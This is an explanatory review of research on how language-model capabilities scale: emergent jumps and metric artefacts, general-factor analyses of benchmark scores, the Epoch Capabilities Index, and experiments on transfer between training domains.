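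On a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. Wei and colleagues also described a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that its design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had suggested. This was a good reason to try more scale before concluding that a method had failed.

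In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the metric could create such jumps. If a ten-step problem is scored as correct only when every step is right, a model that gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, solves the problem with probability *p*^10.

| Chance that each step is right | Chance that all ten are right |
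|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When a problem counts as solved only if all ten steps are correct, a model that improves from 50% to 70% accuracy per step seems to have learned almost nothing, while one that improves from 90% to 99% seems to have made a breakthrough. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving each problem would most likely score zero on a test of 100, as if it lacked the ability altogether.

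Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they rescored the same answers with partial credit for nearly correct ones, the jump became a smooth rise. When they kept strict scoring but used many more problems, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the jumps others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. One requires the exact answer, and the other requires the model to rank the correct option first. They produced apparent jumps in image models too, by choosing a harsh enough metric. Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that larger models perform better, but that there was no evidence of a whole "greater than the sum of its parts".

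### What the metric leaves unexplained

The metric argument explains why a steady improvement can look sudden, but not why the chance of getting each step right improves. The jump still matters, because someone who needs a ten-step calculation to be correct gets little use from a model that is right 70% of the time on each step. The argument also assumes that errors at different steps are independent, which is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged, since one mistake often leads to another.

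Wei and colleagues had already called the argument "at best an incomplete explanation", because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which have no chain of steps. Scoring only the top-ranked option can produce a jump on those tasks too, so a metric that registers small changes is a better test. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports results from such a metric on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam. Even the probability of the correct option stayed flat until pre-training loss fell below a certain level, then began to rise.

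Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. Training begins from random parameter values, so two models with the same design and data can end up different. Because training is expensive, researchers usually train only one model of each size. Zhao and colleagues trained small models from hundreds of random starting points to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the models split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed, with few in between. The likelihood of success rose gradually with size. Anyone who trained one model per size could still see a sudden jump if an unlucky run at one size was followed by a lucky run at the next.

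The two groups remained distinct under a continuous measure of loss, so the metric had not created them. But the ability did not appear at a single model size, since some models succeeded at far smaller sizes than most did.

Zhao and colleagues found the same split on MMLU. They took a language model with half a billion parameters, replaced part of it with random values, and retrained it 80 times on a mix of news and MMLU practice questions. When practice questions made up 10% of the mix, some runs scored near zero because the models did not answer in the multiple-choice format, while others scored 25% or more. A model three times larger consistently scored at least 25%, and adding more practice questions to the smaller model's training had much the same effect. Since guessing gives 25%, much of this jump comes from learning to answer multiple-choice questions rather than learning the subjects.

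Researchers have also found sudden changes inside models. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on particular earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. They examined models of five sizes, with ten random starting points for each size, using copies saved throughout training. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence. The probability it gave the right token stayed very low for a long time, then rose abruptly just as the model began to attend to the relevant earlier tokens. When the researchers copied these attention patterns into a version saved just before the jump, most of the ability appeared immediately. Larger models learned the patterns earlier and more reliably.

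This is better evidence of a real change than a jump in a test score, because it identifies a cause and shows the effect of changing it. But the largest of these models had 410 million parameters, and the tasks were simple, such as copying and completing patterns, so we can't infer that the ability to write a legal argument arises in the same way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that metrics explain some of the reported jumps but not all, and that it is still unclear which changes in behaviour reflect changes in mechanism. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump still appears with a different metric, different test items and a different prompt, and then looking for the mechanism behind it.

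The shape of the scaling curve matters less to the dispute about generality than both sides have tended to assume. A model might suddenly learn to add three-digit numbers but be unable to use what it learned for anything else. Another might improve smoothly on hundreds of tasks because it was gradually acquiring knowledge useful for all of them, or memorising more examples of each.

### More kinds of scale

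These results all concern pre-training. Developers now also scale up reinforcement learning and the computation a model uses to answer a question, and each of these has its own scaling curve.

For reinforcement learning, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that an S-shaped curve described results better than the power laws of pre-training. With *C* for the amount of computation, the share of problems that a model solves is

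*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*R*₁ − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)^*s*),

where *R*₀ is the share at the start, *R*₁ the ceiling, *M* the computation needed to get halfway between them, and *s* the steepness of the curve. Take a model that begins at 30% with a ceiling of 70% and a steepness of 1. It solves 50% of problems when *C* equals *M*, 66% with ten times as much computation, and just under 70% with a hundred times as much. A success rate must level off somewhere, since it cannot exceed 100%, but here it may level off well below that.

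*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that most training runs stop long before the plateau. Until then, a simpler rule fits about as well, with each doubling of computation adding the same number of points. Extrapolating up to twice the computation was very reliable in mathematics and less reliable in coding and planning. A doubling is a small range compared with pre-training, where scaling curves for loss cover more than seven powers of ten.

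Developers also have to divide their computation between pre-training and reinforcement learning. A scaling law in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) implies that the best share for reinforcement learning grows with total computation. This is an extrapolation from the fitted law, which builds on an observed link between more pre-training and better results. That link did not hold on easy benchmarks where strong models were already close to the maximum score.

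The simplest way to use more computation at answering time is to let a model try repeatedly. If it solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model with a 5% chance per attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50. Repeated attempts are very useful for writing a computer program, which can be tested by running it, but much less useful for writing a business plan, because somebody still has to pick out the good one. According to *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026), the best choice of model size and data for pre-training also changes once the computation and benefit of the extra attempts are included.

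Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, argued that "pure scaling" of data and computation had failed to produce general intelligence. He accepted that thinking time would help with some problems, but noted that companies were demonstrating it on mathematics and coding, where they could generate large amounts of verified data. He doubted that it would work as well in the open-ended real world. AI has advanced a great deal since February 2025, so his description of the industry as making "mild improvements" is out of date. But the 2026 proofs of open mathematical problems are not evidence against his doubt about the open-ended real world, because mathematics is one of the fields where he said companies could generate verified data.

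The newer kinds of scale make it harder to say that scale alone brings generality. In pre-training, a developer can add text from the web without deciding which abilities the model should gain. In reinforcement learning, somebody has to choose the problems and find a way to grade the answers, so extra computation goes into particular skills. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* plots results on new problems of the same sort as those in training. Its curves show that more training makes a model better at that sort of problem, which one would also expect of a narrow system like AlphaGo.

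### Forecasting ability instead of scores

*Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that tries to predict a model's underlying ability rather than its score on one benchmark. It uses item response theory, which comes from educational testing and estimates a person's ability and the difficulty of each question together. Its coauthors include Schaeffer and Koyejo, who made the metric argument in 2023.

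In the simplest version, a model with ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *z* correctly with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *z*)).

If a model's ability, *θ*, equals a question's difficulty, *z*, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. The probability is 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty, and 88% if it is two units higher. A fuller version multiplies *θ* − *z* by a measure of how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Truong and colleagues found that ability rose linearly with the logarithm of pre-training computation, so they could estimate *θ* for a larger model and calculate its expected score from the questions' difficulties.

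Apparent jumps may also depend on how much a benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. A steady rise in ability produces a steady rise in the score if the difficulty varies widely, but a jump if the questions are all about equally hard and sharply separate weaker models from stronger ones.

Truong and colleagues tested the method on 6,612 saved copies of models and 37,682 questions from ten multiple-choice benchmarks. They used the probability that the model assigned to the correct option, which contains more information than a right-or-wrong mark. After a one-time calibration on existing results, 50 questions per benchmark were enough to estimate a new model's ability. On seven of the ten benchmarks, the method predicted which training data would produce the better model at least as well as older scaling laws did. Ability estimated from easy science questions also predicted how performance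 on harder ones would rise with scale.

The method failed on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, where the questions were so alike in difficulty that each revealed little about a model's ability. It also needs difficulty estimates from earlier models, so it cannot forecast results on a brand-new benchmark. The largest model in the pre-training experiments had only one billion parameters, and the evidence on repeated attempts comes from just 12 models and 120 questions.

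Moving from easy to hard science questions is also only modest generalisation. Truong and colleagues claim that an ability estimate carries over only between tests that measure the same thing. If a single ability estimate, *θ*, rose with model size and predicted scores in science, law and planning, it would be a general factor and much stronger evidence of generality than any of these curves.

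## What correlations between test scores show about a single general ability

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests looked unrelated. He proposed that a single general ability, *g*, contributed to performance on all of them. Researchers now apply his method to language models, treating models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. They have found that models' scores correlate even more strongly across benchmarks than people's scores do across tests, but a general ability is only one of several possible causes.

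### From a table of scores to a general factor

The method starts from a table with one row per model and one column per test. Because tests use different scales, researchers standardise the scores by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. If *z* is a standardised score, the correlation between tests *a* and *b* is

*r* = the average of *z*(*a*) × *z*(*b*) over all models.

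A correlation of 1 means the scores on both tests rise together in perfect proportion, and 0 means a high score on one is no sign of a high score on the other. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one test that the other can predict, which is about half for a correlation of 0.7. When every pair of tests in a table is positively correlated, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold.

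The next step is to find the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This is the first principal component, and its variance is *λ*₁. Each of the *K* standardised tests has a variance of 1, so the first component accounts for a share *λ*₁/*K* of the total. If every pair of tests has the same positive correlation *r*, then

*λ*₁/*K* = (1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*) / *K*.

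With 12 tests, the largest single factor explains 8% of the variance in scores if the tests are unrelated, 54% if they correlate at 0.5, and 91% if they correlate at 0.9. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the share is typically 40–60% in human testing.

Factor analysis is closely related to this method, but it analyses only the variance that the tests have in common, leaving out whatever is specific to one test, including measurement error. Published studies report percentages of common variance and percentages of total variance, and the two aren't comparable.

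### The pattern in language models

Ilić and Gignac (2024) ran the largest of these studies, analysing 591 models on 12 tests. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) gives the average correlation between their test scores as 0.73. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac thought this factor resembled crystallized intelligence more than fluid intelligence, so they suggested the term "artificial general achievement".

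Other collections of scores look similar. Zhu found an average correlation of 0.79 across 12 benchmarks, with every pair positive. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a general factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on pairs of benchmarks in its own collection. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The small gap is evidence for some kind of generality, because unrelated narrow skills should produce much weaker correlations across categories than within them.

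In one exception, Krakauer found almost no correlation (0.04) between HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. That figure may rest on as few as five models, the minimum number Krakauer required to have scores on both tests.

Correlations also don't measure how good models are. Standardising the scores removes each test's average, so a weakness that every model shares disappears from the analysis. Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models on adapted versions of three psychologists' tests of particular mental abilities. Models did better with text than with images, whereas people found symbolic pattern puzzles harder in text (about 44% correct) than as pictures (81%). Models can therefore have uneven abilities even when there is a strong general factor. The factor shows that some models are better than others at most things, but not that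 any model has a human-like balance of abilities.

### Thomson's hundred skills

Godfrey Thomson, another psychologist, showed in 1916 that a positive manifold doesn't require a general ability. In a hypothetical example, models have 100 small, independent skills, such as carrying a digit in a sum or recognising sarcasm, so a model that is good at one is no more likely to be good at another. Each test draws on 50 of them at random, and a model's score is the sum of its strengths in those 50.

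Two such tests have 25 skills in common on average. If each skill has a variance of 1, each test has a variance of 50, and the part that the two tests share has a variance of 25. The correlation is therefore about

*r* = 25 / √(50 × 50) = 0.5.

With 12 tests of this kind, the first component would account for roughly 54% of the variance, which is within the range found in human test scores. The example includes no general ability, so the component only summarizes the overlap between tests. Krakauer draws this distinction between psychometric *g*, a statistical regularity in scores, and psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes the regularity.

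The correlation between two tests depends on how many skills each test uses. If each test uses *n* of the 100 skills, two tests share *n*²/100 skills on average and correlate at *n*/100. To reproduce Ilić and Gignac's correlation of 0.73, each test would have to use 73 skills, and any two tests would share about 53.

This much overlap is plausible for language models. A law exam and a chemistry exam both require a model to understand written English, follow instructions, keep track of a long question and answer in the right format. Weak models often fail at these things. Zhao and colleagues found that small models scored near zero on MMLU because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format. But as the overlap grows, Thomson's account becomes less of an alternative to generality, because skills that most tests require are useful for most tasks, even if the skills are separate.

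### Size, date, data and money

Correlations between test scores come from differences between models, and the models in these studies differ in much more than ability. Some are a hundred times larger than others, or several years newer. If larger models are better at both law and chemistry, scores on the two tests will correlate even if knowing law doesn't help a model with chemistry.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argued that the general factors in earlier studies were largely stand-ins for model size. Ilić and Gignac's factor had a correlation of about 0.6 with the number of parameters. Using models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models whose parameter counts are known, Kearns fitted a scaling law to each task, subtracted the predicted scores from the actual ones, and correlated what was left. According to Zhu's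 summary, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Squared, these correlations mean that scores on one task predicted about 41% of the variation in scores on another before the adjustment and 23% after it.

Whether this counts against a general ability depends on how size raises scores. If larger models have more of a general ability that helps with both law and chemistry, subtracting the effect of size removes part of what we want to measure. But size might instead improve each skill separately, in which case the subtraction removes a misleading correlation. We can't tell from the scores which is true, because they would be the same in both cases. The remaining correlation of 0.48 is also ambiguous, because models of equal size may have been trained on very different amounts of data.

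Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead of size. Date alone could produce a large correlation between tests. If it explained half of the variation on each of two tests, and nothing else connected them, they would correlate at 0.5. In Zhu's data, date explained about half of the variation in the leading factor. Adjusting for date lowered that factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to about 60%, so the factor still accounted for most of it. Before the analysis, Zhu had predicted a fall of at least 15 percentage points, and reported the actual fall of 14.9 points as a failed prediction. Zhu acknowledges that the adjustment also removes real progress, since newer models benefit from better data and training methods.

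Correlations between benchmarks also depend on which models are included. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a long period tend to show higher correlations. One set of results spans models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two the same way. Differences between recent models are less obvious, so a benchmark that covers only recent models may correlate less with others.

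This complicates Krakauer's most striking result, that the general factor has weakened. Krakauer grouped models by period and analysed their scores on MMLU, HumanEval and two mathematics tests.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
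| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the fall to specialisation. Models that reason at length before answering did especially well on hard mathematics, while others did better on tests of broad recall. Krakauer notes that four models are too few to confirm this explanation, though it may be right. Four models can produce at most three components, so the first would account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random. Saturation could also have weakened the correlations, because once most models score above 90% on a test, the remaining differences are small and partly due to chance.

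Differences in training data could also cause the correlations. Nearly all developers use overlapping collections of web text, but they have different amounts of it and clean it with different degrees of care. The overlap alone can't explain the correlations, because identical data could not make one model better than another. But a larger or cleaner collection contains more law, chemistry and computer code, so a model trained on it should improve in all three. These gains would come from coverage rather than transfer between subjects, yet they would still produce a positive manifold.

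Differences in spending could also make scores on different benchmarks rise together. Laboratories know which benchmarks their customers and rivals watch, and a rich laboratory can pay for mathematics problems, coding exercises and practice at using a web browser. Its models would then outperform a poorer laboratory's in all three areas, even if practice in one did nothing for the others, and the common factor would partly measure budgets. Human intelligence tests have no close equivalent, because people, unlike models, are not built and repeatedly revised to do well on a known set of tests.

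### One factor or several

Even if the first factor only summarizes test scores, it matters whether one factor is enough to summarize them. Zhu's review reports that Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks, while Maimon and colleagues found eight in those of 60 models on 44 benchmarks.

Much of the disagreement comes from the rule for deciding how many factors to keep. The Kaiser rule, which Maimon and colleagues used along with another threshold, keeps any component that accounts for more variance than a single test does. Some components of purely random data also pass, especially when there are many tests and few models. Parallel analysis, which is stricter, generates random tables of the same shape as the real one and keeps a component only if it accounts for more variance than nearly all of its random counterparts.

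Zhu used parallel analysis on scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers in the same way. The data from July 2026 contained 421 model configurations with enough scores to include, where a configuration is one model at one setting for how long it reasons. Only 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks, and the main results come from those. The first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the total variance, and parallel analysis kept only one factor. (A single factor accounts for all the common variance by definition, so Zhu calculated the 74.5% figure from a version with three factors.)

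Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks that take many steps with tools. The four didn't form a factor of their own, though companies might hope such tests reveal something academic exams miss.

Zhu then tried a different test, predicting scores that the analysis had not seen. The procedure hid one benchmark, estimated factors from the other eleven, and used them to predict the hidden scores of models it had also held back. If a single ability explained everything the benchmarks had in common, extra factors should not improve the predictions, but they did slightly. Using three factors instead of one reduced the average squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where the scores have a variance of 1. The improvement also extended to the eight other benchmarks.

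So one factor captures most, but not quite all, of what the 12 benchmarks have in common, and the evidence for the remainder is modest. The advantage appeared with linear prediction methods, which were the most accurate, but reversed with decision-tree methods. The 96 configurations also include the same models at different settings, so they aren't all independent.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

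The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) takes the one-factor description as its starting point. It gives each model a single capability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

score(*m*, *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α* × (*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and *α* its slope. This is the formula from item response theory that Truong and colleagues applied to individual questions, except that here a whole benchmark takes the place of a question. Epoch AI estimates all the numbers together from published results and its own tests, so it can compare two models that have never taken the same benchmark. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

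WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, and the ARC-AGI puzzles both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 23% | 4% |
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 174 | 91% | over 99% |

The steeper benchmark separates models near its difficulty very well but soon saturates. The index can track progress for longer than any single benchmark because new, harder tests replace saturated ones.

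Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, beating the 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) had listed Claude Opus 5.5 level with Astra at 169 in *The Epoch Brief*, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol at 168, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra has since joined Fable 5.2 at the top, according to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year by Epoch AI's calculation, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

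The formula gives each model only one ability score, so these numbers are not evidence that models have a single general ability. If a model had a mathematics ability of 180 and a legal ability of 150, the index would put it somewhere in between, depending on which tests it had taken. How well the formula fits the test results can be evidence. Epoch AI reports that predicted scores closely match actual ones, and that the median correlation between a benchmark and the index is 0.90. However, the lowest correlation is only 0.46, and some correlation is inevitable because each benchmark is an input to the index.

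The choice of tests also affects what "general" means. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 of them to build a separate Cyber ECI. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may receive a low general score despite being very capable in its field, and that developers can raise their scores by optimising for particular benchmarks.

Epoch AI treats a rise from 100 to 110 on its index as equivalent to a rise from 140 to 150, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that nobody has a scale on which one more point always means the same increase in capability. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, found that the index also depends on the cut-off chosen for perfect scores. The formula approaches 100% but never reaches it, so Epoch AI counts a perfect score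 as 99.9%. At ARC-AGI's slope, an expected score of 99% corresponds to a capability 22 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.9% to one 33 points above it.

### Separate scales for mathematics and software

Epoch AI also calculates a Math-ECI and an SWE-ECI, for software engineering. To do this, it keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability using only the benchmarks in one domain (*Domain-specific ECI*). A model with a Math-ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general ECI of 160, but less well on other benchmarks.

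The leading models have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported that, at its release, Astra scored 166 on the general index, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. (Epoch AI refits the index as new results arrive, and Astra's general score later rose to 169.) Claude Fable 5.1 was two points behind on the general index but led in software with 167. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude were similarly stronger in software than in mathematics, though the gap in mathematics had shrunk to within a point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

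These differences are real but fairly small. Astra's mathematics and software scores differ by six points, which equals about five months of progress at the general index's recent pace, while the best general score rose by 24 points between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2. The software scale is a better guide for choosing a programming model, but the general index loses little information when comparing models from different years.

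The separate scales can't show whether mathematics and software have improved at the same rate, because Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on both. This rescales each domain to match the pace of the general index. Even if mathematics had improved twice as fast as software between those two models, both scales would show a rise of 20 points.

### A deep ability or parallel effort

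Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the data behind the index. The first component captured about half of the variance, close to what Thomson's hundred skills would produce. A second component was just large enough to stand out from chance. Models that scored high on it tended to do well on tasks that require using a computer or working as an office assistant, and poorly on vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on it were all versions of Claude, which is why the article calls it "Claudiness".

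The article describes two worlds that could produce such data. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so raising it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability requires separate work, but developers pay for all of them because customers want models with many abilities. Benchmark scores look much the same in both. The article treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

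One way to tell the deep world from the contingent world would be to find a benchmark of something unusual that no developer had trained for, and see whether scores on it correlated with the general component. They should in the deep world, but there would be little reason to expect this in the contingent world. Outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, however, so they can't be sure what is unusual for it. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also tend to attract more attention, which could bias the choice of tests.

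A more direct approach is to train a model on one kind of task and measure the effect on another. Suppose a developer improves every skill that test A requires by the same amount and does nothing else. The three explanations predict different results on test B.

| Why scores on A and B correlate | What happens to the score on B |
|---|---|
| One ability determines both scores | It rises as much as the score on A |
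| Each test uses 50 of Thomson's 100 skills | It rises about half as much |
| The skills are separate, and developers usually pay to improve both | It does not change |

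## What training experiments show about transfer between domains

Researchers measure transfer between two kinds of task, A and B, as a change in score:

transfer from A to B = (score on B after training on A) − (score on B before).

A training experiment compares two versions of the same model, which removes the differences in size, age, pre-training data and budget that make score tables hard to interpret. Coverage is also easier to rule out. If the training problems for A contain nothing like B, the extra training can't have raised the score on B by covering it.

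Pre-training still makes these results hard to interpret. A model that improves at algebra after training on puzzles had already been trained on a great deal of algebra from the web. The puzzles may have taught it a way of reasoning that also works in algebra, or they may only have led it to use algebra it had already learned.

Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, the program marks the attempts, and training makes answers like the correct ones more likely.

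### What carried over and what did not

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 publicly available models, each with the model it was built from, on 16 benchmarks. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained an average of 11.08 points in mathematics and 5.82 in code, but lost 0.27 on knowledge-heavy tests in subjects such as law, finance and medicine.

Different groups had built those models in different ways, so Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one model with 1.5 billion parameters, one on mathematics, one on code and one on knowledge-heavy subjects, using 40,000 problems for each. The mathematics copy gained 3.13 points in mathematics but lost 1.81 across the other two domains, improving at code and getting worse at knowledge-heavy tests. When they repeated the mathematical training with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters, it gained 6.47 points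 in mathematics and 1.41 across the other two domains.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that larger models did not transfer more of their training to other domains. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on mathematics. Scores rose steadily on mathematics tests of every difficulty but barely changed in programming and science. The larger models got worse at a logic puzzle.

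Other experiments found much more transfer, at least into some domains. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one of six domains at a time. The models improved at mathematics, code and science after training on other domains. They improved little at logic puzzles, questions about tables, or predicting a program's output unless they were trained on those tasks directly. Even in mathematics and code, training on other domains helped more on easy tests than on hard ones. Cheng and colleagues suggest that pre-training explains the pattern, since it includes plenty of mathematics, code and science.

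Some of the largest gains came from *Reasoning Gym*, a library of over 100 problem generators. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on the library's algorithmic tasks, and its score rose from 23.8% to 52.9% in algebra and from 0.8% to 23.2% in geometry. Training on games raised algebra scores by 21.8 points, but training on algebra raised game scores by only 0.8 points and lowered scores on puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI by 2.3 points.

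In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured transfer in every direction between four domains. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a newer model with 4 billion parameters, on 5,000 problems each. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

| Domain practised | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
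| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Neither a single shared ability nor entirely separate skills explains the correlated benchmark scores well, given these results. Science practice raised mathematics by 20.8 points, which should not have happened if the skills were entirely separate, but the gain in logic was only 3.6 points, an odd difference if one ability determined all four scores.

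The order of training also matters. A model trained only on science problems scored 38.3% on the science test. Further training on mathematics lowered its science score to 25.4%, but a model trained on mathematics first and science second scored 40.8%. Training on science also lowered logic scores, whether it came before or after training on logic. Mixing the problems avoided much of this damage. A model trained on mathematics, science and logic together scored 95.4% in logic, compared with 88.1% for one trained on logic alone.

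### Why the results differ

Some of the apparent transfer probably comes from a change in how models present their answers. GPQA, the science test in Yang and colleagues' experiment, has four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. The model scored about 10% before training on mathematics and 19.6% after, both worse than guessing. A model that gave a readable answer to every question would rarely do so badly. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning to finish an answer in the expected form, as with the small models that Zhao and colleagues trained on MMLU questions.

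The starting score can also vary widely with the test conditions. Yang and colleagues measured about 40% for the untrained model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured 71.6% for the same untrained model in *Where and What to Reward?*. That is higher than the 62.6% Yang and colleagues recorded after science practice, so a gain of 20 points in one laboratory may largely recover performance that another laboratory measures without any training.

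Format does not explain all of the transfer between domains. Yin and colleagues trained the model on 5,000 conversational prompts, rewarding answers that a second model predicted people would prefer. Its MATH-500 score rose to 79.2%, almost the same as the 79.8% it reached when trained on mathematics. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 20.0% of answers, while format errors were rare before and after training.

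Averages over a few tests can hide contradictory results. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, concluded that training on mathematics improves puzzle-solving but hinders coding, whereas Hu and colleagues found that it helps with coding. In one experiment from the first study, mathematical training raised a Qwen2.5 model's score on HumanEval from 70.1% to 82.0% but lowered its score on MBPP from 64.8% to 39.2%. Both tests require short programs, so the model probably did not become much better and much worse at programming at once. The MBPP prompt included three worked examples and the HumanEval prompt had none, which may partly explain the difference. Li and colleagues also traced some losses after code training to answers that the scoring program could not extract.

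Hu and colleagues' average of −0.27 deserves similar caution because two versions of one coding model in their survey changed in opposite directions outside coding. The 7-billion-parameter version lost 23.3 points, while the 14-billion-parameter version gained 24.3. In their own experiment, the copy trained on knowledge-heavy questions got better at mathematics and worse at knowledge-heavy tests. The amount of knowledge the model had does not by itself explain that result.

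Results also depend on when in training transfer is measured. Tan and colleagues took their problems from the collection that Cheng and colleagues assembled, and both groups used Qwen2.5 models. But Cheng and colleagues reported results from the checkpoint with the best average across all domains, which favours checkpoints that transfer well, while Tan and colleagues tracked scores throughout training. Hu and colleagues found that the gap between gains inside and outside mathematics widened during training, then levelled off.

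The training method also affects transfer. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) taught mathematics to Qwen3-14B-Base in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by having it imitate a stronger model's worked solutions.

| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 60.4% | 87.8% | 85.0% |
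| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

The two versions were about equally good on MATH-500, but reinforcement learning helped with programming, while imitation damaged both other abilities. Huan and colleagues found that imitation changed the model's internal representations and word choice much more than reinforcement learning did, even on tasks unrelated to mathematics. A model may therefore do badly on test B because training overwrote something it had already learned, even if the new skill would have been useful there.

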